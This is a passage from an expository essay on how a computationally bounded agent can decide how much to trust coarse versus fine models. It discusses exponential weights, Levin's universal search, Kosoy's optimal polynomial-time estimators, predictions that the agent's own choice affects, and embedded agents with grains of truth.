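The agent could try to fit its choice more closely to each case by sorting questions into classes and allowing a different best source in each. With k classes there are 2^k ways to assign the two sources, and the agent can treat each assignment as a source. The bound then becomes about 19√k, which is 26 for two classes, such as crowded and sparse Life patterns, and 83 for 20 classes. If each of the 1,000 questions is in its own class, the bound is 589, so the agent would again do better with a coin. The guarantee disappears as the classes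 shrink to single cases, because the agent can't use a source's record in one class to judge it in another unless it assumes the classes are connected.

### Trying every program

For some problems, the agent can check an answer directly and doesn't need to decide whether to trust its source. If a friend claims that 7,614,829 is 271 × 28,099, one multiplication confirms it, however the friend found the factors. The computer scientist Leonid Levin used this idea in an algorithm called *universal search*. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of program length. It checks whatever they output and stops when an answer passes.

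If a program of l bits finds the answer in t steps, universal search finds it in at most about 2^l × t steps, not counting the time spent on checking. The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so universal search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor. For a program of 100 bits, that factor is about 10^30. If the program took a millionth of a second, universal search could take 40,000 trillion years.

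Besides the constant, another obstacle is that universal search finds only answers that a program can recognise, whereas an agent usually has to judge a coarse prediction that it can't verify. If one source predicts 90 live cells after 2^n steps and another predicts 120, there is no known quick way to check which is right.

### The best estimate for a given budget

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives what may be the closest thing to a definition of the right degree of trust. The motivating example is a bet on whether the number on a passing licence plate, 7614829, is prime. About one in 16 numbers of that size is prime. A quick check shows that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide this one, which raises the chance to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds along the way and gets 22%.)

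The number is composite, but its smallest factor is 271. Someone who tests 7, 11, 13 and so on will become steadily more confident that it is prime, reaching about 63% just before trying 271. Each estimate is still about the best one can do after that much work, for a number chosen without regard to its factors.

Kosoy turns this into a definition. Let x be a question drawn at random from a known distribution of questions of size k, and let f(x) be its true answer. An estimator P, which must run in polynomial time, is optimal if every rival polynomial-time program Q satisfies

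E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where ε(k) becomes negligible as the questions get larger. The error of P may be large, as long as no rival's is appreciably smaller. If certain standard assumptions of cryptography are true, there are yes-or-no questions for which the optimal estimator always answers 1/2.

An optimal estimator would serve as an arbitration rule, because no coarse model, truncated run, or quick way of combining them does appreciably better on average. Kosoy also shows that optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. They are calibrated under some conditions, and they add up correctly for mutually exclusive events.

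#### When an optimal estimator exists

Whether such an estimator exists depends on what help it is allowed. Kosoy proves that one exists for every problem if it can use *advice*, a short string that depends on the size of the questions and on the budget, but not on the particular question. The proof simply takes the advice to be the best short program for that size and budget, and finding that program may take an enormous amount of computation or be impossible.

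A more useful theorem covers *samplable* problems, where a fast program can generate typical questions and, for each one, an estimate of the answer that is right on average. Finding the average output of a neural network can be samplable, because a single run on a random input gives an estimate that is very noisy but right on average. For these problems the estimator needs no advice beyond what the sampler uses. It generates some examples, tries every sufficiently short program on them, and answers the real question with the program that had the smallest squared error.

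The construction takes polynomial time but is impractical. With a limit of a million steps per program, it covers only programs of up to 19 bits, which is less than three characters of text. There are about a million such programs, and testing each on 130,321 examples can take about 10^17 steps in total.

Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose all questions of a given size have the same answer. A rival estimator with one bit of advice per size could then answer every question correctly. Kosoy shows that an optimal estimator can't do appreciably worse than a rival with so little advice, so it would have to be nearly perfect too. If no fast program can be nearly perfect, there is no optimal estimator. This impossibility result applies to special problems, not to arbitration in general.

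Where optimal estimators exist, the average squared difference between any two of them becomes small, under mild conditions, as the questions get larger. They can still disagree completely about one licence plate, or about all plates below some length. The existence theorems also average the margin ε over a very wide range of budgets, so an estimator can count as optimal and still do badly with the agent's particular budget.

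The definition also needs a distribution of questions. If the friend chose the number from a list of products of two large primes, the 24% is much too high. This distribution is the fourth input that the no-free-lunch theorems require, and in Kosoy's theory the agent must supply it.

### When the choice changes the answer

So far, the agent's choice of level has not affected what it is trying to predict. But suppose an investment fund has a coarse model that identifies underpriced shares. The more the fund trusts the model, the more it buys, which pushes up prices and makes the model wrong more often. Say the model is right with probability 0.9 − 0.6q when the fund's trust in it is q. If the fund's trust is 0.9, the model is right only 36% of the time. The fund's trust matches the model's accuracy only when q = 0.9 − 0.6q, which gives a q of about 0.56.

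If the model is right exactly when the fund's trust in it is below 1/2, no figure for that trust is consistent. The problem is the same as with the adversary who always contradicts the rule, but here the fund's own effect on the market makes the rule wrong. If the market's response to the fund's trust is continuous, a consistent figure exists, as with the traders in logical induction, but the fund still has to find it.

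*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of agents in this position. These agents treat themselves as part of the universe they are learning about, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent's choice is then also evidence about what similar agents will do. If the fund trusts the coarse model, it should expect other funds with the same software to trust it too, and prices to move even further.

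The agents' predictions converge to the truth if they start with some credence in a correct description of the universe, including themselves. This condition, called a *grain of truth*, is hard to meet. An agent that considers every computable universe is generally not computable itself, so it doesn't consider any universe that contains it. Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition with hypothetical devices called reflective oracles.

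The solution assumes far more computing than any budget allows. The agents start with beliefs about all computable universes, and Meulemans and colleagues describe them as idealised. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a related agent with consistent beliefs about its own behaviour and shows that its results are computable in the limit. The results are therefore closer to ordinary computation than the word "oracle" suggests, but a limit computation has no known stopping time. The theory explains how an agent's beliefs about itself can be consistent, but it doesn't explain how the agent can reach those beliefs before it has to choose.

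### What each view would accept

People who judge models by their record can accept exponential weights as a rule. The method takes little computation and comes with a guarantee for any finite number of questions, provided the answers become known. It doesn't justify a degree of trust in any particular case, but most of these people would say that nobody should have expected it to.

That answer won't satisfy someone who, like ARC, wants an estimate to rest on a heuristic argument about the fine model's output. They want a rule that derives the degree of trust from the structure of the two models and adjusts it when someone points out a connection the argument missed. Kosoy's definition requires that no rival with the same computing budget do better on average, but it doesn't require reasons for the estimate. An estimator that finds its answer by trying every short program would meet the definition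 without providing such an argument.

Those who think a coarse model is right about a limited set of questions would accept a rule that determines whether a given question is in that set. The rule would either provide a proof that the model can be fully trusted on that question or be inconclusive. Israeli and Goldenfeld's test for cellular automata is such a rule, but it doesn't extend to systems with continuous variables.

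Finally, someone who treats the choice of level as a decision about how to use computation needs to know how much to trust each level only if it helps them decide well. They would accept any rule whose decisions are good enough to justify the computation it uses, including the computation used to decide what to compute.
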